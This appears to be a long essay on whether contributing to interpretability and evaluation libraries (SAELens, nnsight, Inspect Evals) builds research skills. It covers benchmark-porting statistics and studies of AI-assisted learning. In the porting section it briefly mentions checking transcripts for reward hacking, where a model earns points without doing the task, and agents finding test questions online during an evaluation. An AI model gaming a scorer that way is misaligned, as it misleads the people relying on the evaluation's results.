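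In their instructions for coding agents, the SAELens maintainers ask for tests of the core logic and warn against testing superficial things such as array shapes. They want some tests with inputs so simple that only correct code can pass. For a loader, such a test could use an autoencoder with two features and hand-picked weights, whose output the contributor works out on paper. Writing this test requires understanding the method, so writing a loader supports the first premise, that library work exercises research skills, better than writing an adapter for a model that resembles Llama.

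### What version 6 asked of contributors

Before version 6 of SAELens, the different types of autoencoder shared one set of options. The number k for a TopK autoencoder, for example, was stored in a general field for extra arguments. Version 6 gave each type its own class with its own options, so contributors can now add a type by writing a new class, mostly without changing the others. The maintainers also separated the training code from the code that runs language models, so that researchers can train autoencoders on vision models or anything else.

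According to the *sae-lens* release record on the package index piwheels, the first trial version of 6.0.0 came out on 26 April 2025 and the final version on 14 July. The maintainers were still releasing updates to version 5 two days before the final release. Anyone with a half-finished change to the training options that spring probably had to rewrite it.

The maintainers removed about ten old options because the number of settings confused new users and the best training practices had changed. One was "ghost grads", a trick for reviving features that had stopped activating during training. Someone had read about the trick, written the code and got it merged.

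In version 6, the maintainers also raised the default JumpReLU bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 and the default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. Training cannot adjust a JumpReLU threshold in the ordinary way, because a tiny shift in the threshold usually changes nothing. The usual workaround uses only the feature values in a narrow band around the threshold, and the bandwidth is the width of that band. A researcher who relied on the defaults would get a different autoencoder from the same data after upgrading. The maintainers kept old loading code working, with a warning, because that was the code most users had.

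People may not use a method even after it is in the library. One contribution to SAELens, released soon after the TopK fix, added a way to store only the active features and their positions instead of all 16,384 values. Its commit log runs from a first configuration flag through making the format compatible with TransformerLens, replying to review comments and repairing logging. The contributors first switched the class back to ordinary storage by default, in case users had built on the class. They then turned the new method off by default for training as well, until they could make it faster.

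### How nnsight runs an experiment

An autoencoder needs activations, and SAELens works with activations from any source, including nnsight. Contributors to nnsight work on a different problem, running a user's experiment inside a model that may be too big for the user's computer.

The example on the nnsight package page zeroes the output of GPT-2's first layer, reads the output of the seventh, and keeps the final logits, all inside a trace block. In the original design by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the library recorded such instructions as a graph without running them. Some connections in the graph took values out of the model's computation, and others put values back in. When the block ended, the library joined the graph to the model's computation and ran both together.

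The combined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher can insert a value from layer 3 at layer 7, but cannot insert layer 7's output at layer 3 in the same run, because layer 7 depends on layer 3. That takes two runs, one to save the value and one to insert it. In the current version, the user writes instructions in the order the model will reach them, and a variable receives its real value when the model gets to that point.

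On one machine, nnsight has little advantage in speed. In the team's 2024 benchmarks, activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B took about a third of a second with both nnsight and TransformerLens. Loading the model took 6 seconds with nnsight and 21 with TransformerLens, probably because TransformerLens converted the weights to its own format. Those figures predate TransformerLens 3, which does not convert the weights by default.

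The advantage comes with large models. When the user adds remote=True, nnsight sends the experiment to NDIF, the team's shared service. In the 2024 design, a router passes it to the first of several groups of processors, each of which holds part of the model's weights. The first group sends a full copy to the others, and they all run the experiment together. The first group then collects and stores the results, and the user's computer fetches whatever the user marked with .save().

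The choice of what to save greatly affects how much data has to be transferred. Llama 3.1 405B uses 16,384 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers. For a text of 1,000 tokens in a 16-bit format, that is about 33 megabytes per layer and 4 gigabytes in all. Transferring all of it would take more than a minute at about 60 megabytes a second, the connection speed Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used in one comparison. If the experiment computes the logit difference on the server, it only has to send back a few bytes. In their tests on a range of models, remote runs were faster than local ones once a model had about 3 billion parameters.

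Many researchers use the same running copy of a model, so one person's changes must not affect another's results. Each user works with a copy of the parameters, and changes disappear when the run ends. Anthropic's Garcon let users run arbitrary code in the model, so each user needed a separate running copy of the model.

This gives contributors systems work that has little to do with any particular interpretability method, such as moving experiments between machines, splitting a model across processors, and isolating users from one another. Much of the recent work involves vLLM, which companies use to serve models quickly. The release notes for nnsight 0.5.14 credit a contributor called Butanium, listed separately from the NDIF team, with a vLLM fix, better handling of inputs, and type annotations. Packaging also takes effort, since version 0.8.4 has separate compiled files for five versions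 of Python on Windows, macOS, and Linux.

Beginners get less help with nnsight than with TransformerLens. In mid-2026, Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories*, an index of tasks that maintainers label as suitable for newcomers, listed no open tasks for nnsight or the NDIF server. The project directs people who want to understand the internals to a long technical document. According to *Remote Execution*, a documentation page for another tool, lmprobe, NDIF accepts only users based in the United States, though the NDIF front page doesn't mention this limit. The server code is public, so contributors elsewhere can run a small model on their own copy.

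### Library code and project code

A researcher who has written useful code has to decide whether to offer it to the library or keep it in a fork, a separate copy of the library that they can change freely.

In the spring of 2024, TransformerLens contributors added classes for running sparse autoencoders inside the library's models. Meyer listed this among the features merged in his first month as maintainer. In the same announcement, he reported that he had removed the autoencoder class "at the last minute" before version 2.0 and sent its users to SAELens. He does not give a reason, but the timing suggests that he did not want to commit to code that might soon need to change. Under his new numbering rules, anything in 2.0 would have had to stay until 3.0, which was released almost two years later. SAELens's developers could change their autoencoder code whenever the method changed.

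Sam Stevens develops saev, a library for sparse autoencoders that he built mainly for images. In Stevens, in *How to Start New Projects with saev*, the advice is to fork the library and work inside the copy, with each project in its own folder. His own project applies autoencoders to recordings of birdsong. It needs a new type of dataset and support for a model that accepts audio, and he plans to send both back to the main library once he has published results. Other people may want to load audio. The code specific to birdsong is of no use to them, so he tells researchers in his position to keep such code in their own forks. (His own will stay in saev, he admits, because he is the main developer.)

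Stevens recommends contributing a change back to the library if it is broadly useful and not too restrictive. Contributors also need to consider who will maintain the code. If it stays in a fork, its author has to merge in the library's updates or go without them. If the library accepts it, the maintainers have to keep it working for as long as they keep the feature.

A separate package can avoid both. *nnterp* (2025) gives nnsight a common set of names across models and checks that they point to the right places. Its users get Hugging Face's exact computations with a consistent interface. This approach spared the nnsight maintainers from taking on the naming scheme and nnterp's developers from maintaining a copy of nnsight, but a change in nnsight can break the package. Five months later, Larson released TransformerLens 3, which also puts standard names on top of Hugging Face's own code,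 so researchers now have two tools that do much the same thing.

### Learning a tool that others replace

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, released another tool, interp-engine, on 31 August 2026. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), the post that announced it, describes 34 standard hook points that work across models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The engine runs on vLLM, and Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model. A demonstration with a single analysis method was about 7 times faster. Both figures are the developer's own measurements, and the comparison is with Hugging Face's ordinary code, not with nnsight, which can also run on vLLM.

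While checking more than 50 models against Hugging Face and other interpretability tools, Lin found and helped fix wrong outputs in some of those tools. The comparison scripts are public. He expects people to use the engine through their coding agents, and those who do won't need to remember its commands as much.

Methods change about as fast as tools. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* featured new kinds of sparse autoencoder in its April 2025 update, and by June its main subject was circuit tracing, which maps how features affect one another. Later posts covered natural language autoencoders in May 2026, the Jacobian lens in July, and an improved version of that lens in October. Someone who learned SAELens' training options in spring 2025 would have seen the maintainers rearrange them that July and much of the field's attention move elsewhere within a year.

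Older work on sparse autoencoders is still useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on tools like these a lower priority. But the same post announces autoencoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion parameters, and researchers need working loaders to use them. Neuronpedia was still adding more of these autoencoders in June 2026.

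Some of what a contributor learns from a tool remains useful after the tool falls out of use. Knowledge of option names and class structures lasts only until the next major version, but someone who has traced a missing factor of 0.5 through a loader can apply the same checks to a new engine's hook points. Lin's comparisons found errors of this general kind in tools that other researchers were already using.

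## Porting a benchmark into Inspect and checking the score

Someone who ports a benchmark into Inspect has to reproduce a score, such as a certain model answering 60 per cent of the questions correctly. Someone writing a TransformerLens adapter can rerun a model and get the same logits to about four decimal places, but benchmark scores vary more because language models' output is usually partly random. When the port's score differs from the published one, the contributor has to work out whether the cause is a mistake or chance, and volunteers often can't afford to run enough questions to tell.

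### The parts of an evaluation

Besides the dataset, solvers and scorer, some Inspect evaluations need a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model can run code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* has examples with and without one. Its HellaSwag example, which tests common sense by asking which of four endings best continues a short description, runs without a sandbox. Its capture-the-flag example uses one because the model has to search a Linux machine for a hidden piece of text, the flag.

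| Part | HellaSwag | Capture the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Descriptions, each with four endings and the correct one marked | Challenge descriptions and the files for each |
| Solver | One multiple-choice question to the model | An agent that runs commands and reads the output |
| Scorer | Compares the model's letter with the correct one | Looks for the flag in the submitted answer |
| Sandbox | None | A Docker container, a small isolated Linux system |

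A contributor can make a mistake in each part without raising an error. HellaSwag labels the correct ending with a number, counting from 0, but Inspect expects a letter, so the tutorial has a short function that turns 0 into A, 1 into B and so on. Anyone who copied that function for a dataset that counts from 1 would shift every correct answer by one letter.

The capture-the-flag agent stops after 30 messages. If such a limit is too low, a capable model fails because it runs out of turns. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises having a capable model attempt the task to see how many turns it takes.

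Scorers range from a plain text comparison to a model's judgement. One of the tutorial's datasets includes a question about how to store passwords securely, and a model grades the answers because a good one can take many forms. The model under test grades its own answers unless the contributor names a different grader.

Sandboxes matter most for agents. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* page, evaluations often need one when the model's tools run arbitrary code, each question needs its own files, or a cybersecurity test needs a network of machines to attack.

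### From the paper to a working port

Suppose a paper presents 2,000 four-option science questions and reports that one model scores 60 per cent. The contributor first has to find out what the paper leaves out. It may omit the full prompt, which part of the dataset the authors used, or what they did when the model gave no clear answer.

Scoring unclear answers differently can alone change the result by 5 points. If the model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 32 wrong and never settles on a letter for the other 8, it scores 60 per cent if those 8 count as wrong and 65 per cent if they are excluded, as they may have been in the paper.

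*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals, which by then had more than 70 evaluations. The maintainers often had to investigate mismatches because benchmark authors had not published their exact settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the endpoint, the address through which a company serves a model.

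A missing temperature setting can change a score substantially. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1. At normal temperature, the model gets two thirds of them right on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so it correctly answers the three quarters of questions where its chance was above one half. The same model therefore scores about 8 points higher at temperature zero than at normal temperature.

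Running the original code answers many of these questions, but Abbas and colleagues also ran into buggy reference implementations. A contributor who finds a bug in the original has to choose between matching the published score and computing the correct one. It is probably safest to copy the bug, confirm that the port reproduces the published score, and then fix the bug in a new version of the task.

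Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* describes the steps for porting a benchmark. The project no longer accepts code for new benchmarks, but the steps are still useful to people who host theirs elsewhere. The maintainers suggest looking for existing versions in other frameworks and adapting their code, with credit. They also ask contributors to log each design decision, the reason for it and its likely effect on the results.

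Before writing the whole port, the contributor tries 5 to 10 questions with a cheap model and reads the prompts and answers. They also pin the dataset to one revision, so that a later correction by its owners doesn't silently change the scores.

The scorer needs its own tests. One test runs a gold solver, which skips the model and submits the correct answer to every question. If it doesn't score 100 per cent, either the scorer or the dataset code is wrong. A solver that guesses at random should score about 25 per cent on four-option questions. The contributor also recomputes a few real scores by hand, including awkward cases such as correct answers in lower case or with a stray space.

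If a model does the grading, error bars don't account for its mistakes. If the grader accepts a tenth of the wrong answers, a model that should score 60 per cent will score 64, even with ten thousand questions. The Inspect Evals maintainers recommend collecting 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger grader and using them to correct the scores.

Finally, the contributor reads the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. Abbas and colleagues checked them for broken tools, which lower scores, and for reward hacking, where a model earns the point without doing the task. Transcripts matter most for agent benchmarks, which often contain a few very different tasks. If an agent completes none of them, the contributor can't tell from the score alone whether the tasks are hard or the tools are broken.

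For a complete new evaluation, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required a written analysis of the transcripts for every model tested. If there were more than 100 transcripts, the contributor could analyse a random 100. The maintainers said that producing the whole set of documents was quite a lot of work and advised against doing it without a coding agent.

### Whether the score matches

Abbas and colleagues had contributors run frontier models on each benchmark and check that the results were within 5 per cent of the reference. They asked for the full dataset where feasible, but because of the cost, contributors often used a random subset limited to $100 or to 10–20 per cent of the data.

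Whether such a subset can support a 5 per cent check depends on its size. For questions that are simply right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error of a score p on n questions and the 95 per cent interval around it:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

With p = 0.6 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.049 and the 95% interval is plus or minus 9.6 points, so a correct port could easily score 53 or 67. A sample of 100 questions is too small for a 5-point tolerance, because about a quarter of correct ports would fall outside it by chance, and a port with a bug that lowers the score by 5 points would pass about half the time.

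To shrink the interval to 5 points, the contributor needs

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / 0.05)² = 0.24 × 1,537 ≈ 370

For the imaginary benchmark with 2,000 questions, a 20 per cent subset (400 questions) is just large enough, and a 10 per cent subset (200 questions) is too small. The $100 limit covers 370 questions if each costs at most 27 cents. Twenty-seven cents is plenty for a multiple-choice question, but a question that takes an agent dozens of steps can cost more.

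Abbas and colleagues do not specify whether 5 per cent means percentage points or a proportion of the score. If it is a proportion, the tolerance for a model that scores 60 per cent is only 3 points, and checking that takes about 1,025 questions. For a model that scores 10 per cent, the tolerance is half a point, and checking it takes nearly 14,000 questions.

Even with 370 questions, a port whose true score is 5 points too low passes about half the time, because its measured scores scatter around the edge of the tolerance. An equivalence test is stricter because it accepts the port only if the whole confidence interval around the measured difference lies within a margin fixed in advance. With 1,000 questions the interval is about 3 points either way, so for a 5-point margin the measured difference would have to be under 2 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in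 Language Models* (2026) uses tests of this kind to compare models.

In the newer *Make an Evaluation Report*, the Inspect Evals maintainers set an even lower budget, asking for the whole dataset or $5 of computing per model, whichever is cheaper. They prefer three models from at least two providers and consider fewer than 20 questions too few for a meaningful evaluation. With 20 questions at 60 per cent accuracy, the interval is plus or minus 21 points.

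A run this small can still catch large errors. If the dataset code shifted every correct answer by one letter, a model that would otherwise score 60 per cent would score about 13 per cent, and 20 questions are enough to notice that difference. Testing three models also helps, since a scoring bug would probably lower all their scores, but a subset with unusually hard questions would lower them too.

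### Repeats and paired comparisons

A contributor can also reduce the noise in a score by asking the model each question several times. Repeats average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they can't correct for an unusually easy or hard set of questions.

To choose the number of repeats K, Abbas and colleagues take 100 random questions and run each one 10 times. They then apply Miller's rule:

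E[σ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

Here σ² is the variance of the model's scores on one question, E[σ²] is its average over the questions, and Var(x̄) is the variance of the average score between questions. Once the left side is much smaller than the right, more repeats hardly help.

Miller works through a case in which difficulty ranges evenly from questions the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. There E[σ²] is 1/6 and Var(x̄) is 1/12, so K repeats multiply the variance of the overall score by (1 + 2/K) / 3. On 100 questions this gives:

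| Repeats of each question | Variance compared with one run | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | ± 9.8 points |
| 2 | 67% | ± 8.0 points |
| 4 | 50% | ± 6.9 points |
| 6 | 44% | ± 6.5 points |
| No limit | 33% | ± 5.7 points |

Repeating this subset cannot narrow the interval to 5 points, however many repeats are run. A single pass over 400 questions would give an interval of 4.9 points and cost the same as four repeats of 100 questions. A contributor should therefore spend money on new questions first, and on repeats only after using the whole benchmark.

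The published score and the port's score now come from the same questions, so question difficulty cancels out. The only noise left is what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question. It can still be large. In Miller's example, the scores from two correct runs over the same 500 questions would be within 5 points of each other 95 per cent of the time.

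Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove this noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make the score a less precise measure of skill. With his evenly spread questions, a model at temperature zero gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions.

A contributor who can run the reference code has a better option, the paired comparison. Both versions answer the same questions, and the contributor analyses the difference on each one. Abbas and colleagues use the method to compare two models, but it works for two versions of a benchmark as well. The variance of the difference is

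Var(A − B) / n = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when both versions tend to do well on the same questions and poorly on the same ones. An unpaired comparison leaves it out, so the shared variation in difficulty is counted as noise.

Suppose a model scores 60 on 100 questions with the reference code and 58 with the port. It gets 11 questions right only with the reference code and 9 right only with the port. Comparing just the two totals gives a difference of 2 points, plus or minus 13.6, while comparing question by question narrows the margin to plus or minus 8.8.

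Some of the remaining noise comes from the model answering differently in the two runs. To remove this noise when testing the scorer, the contributor can save one set of answers and grade it with both scorers. Any disagreement then comes from the scorers, and the contributor can look at the answers that the two scorers graded differently.

Pairing and repeats work best together. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired test can detect the difference. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4.

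All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent, and in many benchmarks they aren't. MGSM contains 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, and DROP asks many questions about each passage. Miller measured standard errors 1.9 times as large as the simple formula gives for MGSM and 3 times as large for DROP. A contributor who sampled whole passages from DROP to get 370 questions would have a much less precise score than the calculation above suggests.

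These calculations apply to leaderboards too. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Work on the framework itself

A change to Inspect itself rarely has a published score to match. Anthony Duong, whose seven months of work on the Inspect projects appear on Manifund, added support for renewing API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. He also let users set up sandboxes from Compose files, a standard format for describing groups of containers. To get such features right, a contributor has to know how outside services behave and what users expect, but needs little knowledge of benchmark statistics.

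Contributors can do much of this work outside the main project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Extensions* page lists the parts that anyone can add from a separate package, including model providers, sandboxes, storage systems and tools that approve or reject a model's actions. Inspect finds them without special registration. Duong wrote a package for running sandboxes on Modal, a cloud-computing service, and Meridian Labs later based part of its own sandbox package on Duong's.

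Contributors to the framework also have to keep up with frequent releases. The release list for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows ten in September 2026. The log viewer is a web application written in TypeScript, but people who work only on the Python code can ignore it.

Decisions in the framework, good or bad, affect more benchmarks than decisions in a single port. Miller notes that Inspect's built-in standard error is correct for scores of any kind, so anyone who writes a benchmark in Inspect can use it without deriving the calculation. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong answers even where answers could earn partial credit, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

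### Questions that become training data

A public benchmark can end up in the training data of later models, and a model that has seen the questions and answers may score well from memory. Under the Inspect Evals methodology, contributors should consider and document this risk. Porting a benchmark may add little exposure, since the project preferred benchmarks whose data was already public.

One reply is to publish some questions and keep the rest private, as a holdout set. If a model does much better on the public questions, it has probably seen them. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* describes this approach and its limits. The researchers have to keep the holdout set private, and an AI company could in principle recover the questions from its own service's records, although the post describes this as unlikely. An agent with internet access may also find the public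 questions during the test, even if its developer kept them out of the training data.

Sample size is a problem here too, because the public and private sets contain different questions, which rules out a paired comparison. With 500 questions in each set and scores of about 60 per cent, the gap between the two scores has an interval of plus or minus 6 points, so memorisation worth 3 or 4 points would usually go unnoticed.

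Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to access other researchers' private test sets, so Inspect Evals had trouble obtaining results on them. They suggest a central, trusted arrangement for storing these test sets and giving access to them.

A stronger form of the objection is that companies train towards a benchmark on purpose. In *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, a former iOS engineer whom Jay addresses as Declan describes porting a test of moral reasoning and then worrying about the effect of such work. Several AI safety people had told Declan that most evaluations advance AI capabilities more than safety, since a test of frontier mathematics helps companies make models better at mathematics.

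Jay, who reviewed the port, partly agreed. He suggested asking whether one would be happy for AI companies to train on the benchmark. For frontier mathematics the answer may be no, and the knowledge gained from the benchmark has to justify the help it gives them. For moral reasoning under uncertainty, one may actively want them to train on it. This is a sensible test for choosing a benchmark to port, but if companies train on a moral reasoning benchmark, its score no longer shows how a model reasons about new cases.

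### Research skills in a port

Porting a benchmark gives the contributor practice in working out what an experiment involved from an incomplete description, which researchers need to do whenever they build on someone else's results. The contributor also practices testing a benchmark before trusting it and judging whether a difference in scores is larger than the noise. These skills carry over directly to research on AI systems, and adapter work involves little of this statistical work. So the first premise, that library work exercises the skills of alignment research, holds for a port that the contributor checks carefully.

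The contributor doesn't choose what to measure or write the questions. They also do little elicitation, the search for prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance. Abbas and colleagues ran models without elicitation for consistency, and acknowledged that this could favour some models over others. A researcher testing whether a model can do something dangerous needs to do elicitation.

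The Inspect Evals checklist required some research judgement, because contributors had to submit a report on whether the benchmark measures what its name claims and whether its data and scoring are valid. But a contributor who concluded that a benchmark was badly designed could only port the original design, since designing a better one was a separate project.

Declan's port took under three weeks, and it was closer to the old job of writing code to a specification and testing it well than anything else Declan tried during the career change. An experienced programmer can probably do much of a port without learning anything about measurement. The learning comes mostly when the score differs from the paper's and the contributor has to find out why. If the contributor runs only a small subset of the benchmark, a flawed port can match the published score by luck, and the contributor may never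 investigate.

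## Whether the contributor learns, and from what

When a port reproduces a published score, the project has a working benchmark, but the person who wrote the port may not have learned to do anything new. The second premise, that contributing builds the contributor's skills as well as helping the project, depends on whether they have. A contributor can learn from doing the task, from having others review it, and from maintaining the code afterwards.

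### Doing the task

A contributor learns most from an adapter or a loader when it fails, and the feedback is faster than in most parts of research. If the logits differ from Hugging Face's by 0.001, the contributor guesses at a cause, runs the 64-bit comparison, and knows within minutes whether rounding explains the difference.

How much someone learns depends on what they could already do. Most of the work on the moral reasoning benchmark was familiar to Declan, who mainly came away thinking that this kind of job was promising and that maintaining a framework would probably be more interesting than writing benchmarks for one. That is useful to know before a career change, but it is one person's impression, and nobody tested what Declan could do before and after.

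The port was also Declan's first project with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A capable agent can now read the paper, write the port, run the tests and fix whatever fails. A contributor who leaves all of this to the agent may get a merged pull request and learn very little.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much less people learn when AI does part of the work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each person had 35 minutes for two small tasks, writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search, and 26 people, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution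 on request. All 52 then took the same 27-point quiz without AI, with 14 questions that asked them to find bugs, read code and explain concepts.

The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher on average. That is 15 per cent of the quiz, although the paper puts the gap at 17 per cent. In its own summary of the experiment, Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 67 per cent without AI and 50 per cent with it. The paper also reports the gap as an effect size:

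d = (average without AI − average with AI) / standard deviation of the scores = 0.738

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70 per cent of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval for d runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

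The biggest gap was on the debugging questions. The typical person without AI hit three errors during the tasks, and the typical person with it hit one. Many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio's functions, which the quiz also covered. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors, but this is still a hypothesis because they did not assign errors at random. It fits the work on adapters and loaders, where the contributor learns how a model works by finding out why the numbers are wrong.

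### How people used the assistant

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six styles:

| Style of use | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
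| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. People who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than people who pasted it.

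The participants chose their own styles, so the table cannot establish that a contributor can use AI freely as long as they ask for explanations. Someone who is curious about Trio, or already good at this kind of programming, may ask about concepts and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. The groups are also tiny, and Anthropic makes no causal claim about them.

Other trials show a similar pattern, though they disagree about whether access to AI helps or harms overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Those with access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people in all, assistance improved performance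 at first but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations once people had to work alone, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

People in these trials still chose how to use the AI, so their abilities may explain some of the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same problem. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

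### From a 35-minute task to a pull request

Like a first contribution, the Trio experiment involved learning an unfamiliar library by completing small tasks in it. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the result is relevant to experienced engineers who want to move into AI safety. (Anthropic's summary describes the participants as mostly junior, which doesn't match the paper's breakdown.) At every level of experience, participants without AI scored higher on average.

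In other ways the experiment is a poor match for open-source contribution. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat $150, so participants had little reason to care about Trio afterwards. They took the quiz right after the task, and nobody reviewed their code. A contributor who spends two weeks on an adapter has more time to notice what they don't understand, and may need the knowledge for the next one.

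Participants had to decide what to ask the chat assistant and move its code into their own files, while newer coding agents edit the files directly. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to this with 54 computer science students, who had to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some worked with an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines.

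The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code, with an effect size above 0.8. Everyone then had 20 minutes to extend their page, for example with a reset button, using only the limited chatbot. The agent group did not do much better on this task, although they started with better code. After adjustment for the quality of the starting code, they did worse.

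This experiment measured whether students understood the code they had just submitted, not whether they had acquired a skill they could use elsewhere. But contributors probably need to understand their own code to learn anything general from it. With the agent, students who knew little web development submitted code as accurate as the stronger students' but understood less of what they submitted. So the quality of a pull request may be a poor guide to what its author understands.

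Contributors who plan to let an agent write the code may learn somewhat more by studying it carefully, but this may not replace writing it themselves. In the same experiment, the seven students who accepted the agent's edits file by file answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 per cent for the six who accepted edits automatically. However, the first group had known more to begin with, and still scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code.

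It is also hard to stick to a decision to work without AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot runs, 35 per cent and then about 25 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, the second time after explicit warnings. They were paid crowd-workers with an incentive to finish quickly. A volunteer who hopes to learn has a better reason to avoid AI, but also wants to get a pull request merged.

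### Being reviewed

A reviewer can teach things that the contributor would not have found alone, such as a convention of the project or a case they never considered. In the comma example, a contributor who has only seen "1,000" learns from the reviewer that "1,5" can also be a number.

The best-known study of what people get out of code review is Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review* (2013). They watched and interviewed 17 Microsoft employees, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. All but one of the interviewees gave learning as a reason for review, although the researchers had not planned to ask about it. Learning ranked lower in the survey, where 8 per cent of programmers called knowledge transfer their first reason and 38 per cent put it among their top three, while 44 per cent put finding defects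 first.

Bacchelli and Bird classed 12 of the 570 comments, or 2 per cent, as knowledge transfer. In these, the reviewer pointed the author to documentation or a website. This definition is narrow, since authors can also learn when someone finds a bug in their code. Adding the 78 comments on defects and the 58 on better coding practices brings the total to 148, or 26 per cent.

Most of the defects were simple logic errors, such as a forgotten special case, and only six comments concerned high-level problems. Contributors can therefore expect reviewers to catch a missed case like "1,5" more often than they question the whole approach. The second most common kind of comment consisted of reviewers' attempts to understand the change and contributors' replies. Explaining a change probably helps the contributor understand it too, but the study didn't measure that.

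How well a contributor learns from review depends on the reviewer. Among the programmers surveyed, 91 per cent said they took longer to review files they did not know, and 82 per cent said that people familiar with a file gave different feedback, usually deeper. A small library's maintainers know it best, and TransformerLens has two. Microsoft's reviewers also had an incentive to teach, which volunteers may lack, because they would keep working with the code's author.

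Later research has not settled how much people learn from review. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) compares five studies of what developers expect from review and concludes that the studies use terms such as "learning" and "knowledge sharing" inconsistently and without careful definitions. According to *Measuring Information Diffusion in Code Review at Spotify* (2024), only three earlier studies had measured the exchange of information. The Spotify researchers studied links that developers deliberately add to review discussions. They acknowledge that information and knowledge differ, and a developer can post a link that nobody reads. To show that review teaches, researchers would have to test whether contributors repeat the same kinds of mistakes less often in later changes.

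Review might also catch a contributor who let an agent do the thinking, but the contributor could have the agent answer the reviewer's questions too. If a SAELens reviewer asked why a loader doubles the JumpReLU threshold, a contributor who couldn't answer at once, having never worked through the rescaling, could paste the agent's reply. In Inspect Evals, a language model writes the first review, so an agent-written change can go through a round of comments and corrections before a person has thought about the code.

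### Staying on as a maintainer

Some mistakes become visible only after a release. Whoever wrote the wrong rotary constant for Llama 3.1 in TransformerLens would have learned from the correction only if they were still following the library. The contributor who added "ghost grads" to SAELens had to be following that project at version 6 to find out why the method was removed.

Maintenance teaches the long-term consequences of decisions. A contributor can read in the release notes that a function was renamed, but someone who has to answer the users whose code broke is likely to think harder before renaming another. Maintainers also review other people's changes, and the Microsoft interviewees thought that both reviewers and authors learned from this.

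The evidence here is maintainers' own accounts, such as Meyer's description of the old demonstrations that no longer ran, because the studies of review and mentoring did not follow people through years of maintenance. Feedback is also slow, and some comes only with the next major version, so a contributor who fixes a few issues and moves on will learn hardly anything this way.

### Programmes with mentors

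Newcomers can also join a programme that provides tasks, deadlines and a mentor. The largest body of evidence comes from Google Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software for three months after a month of getting to know the project. *Empirical Analysis of Pull Requests for Google Summer of Code* (2024) lists hands-on experience among the programme's benefits, but this describes what students do and doesn't measure what they learn.

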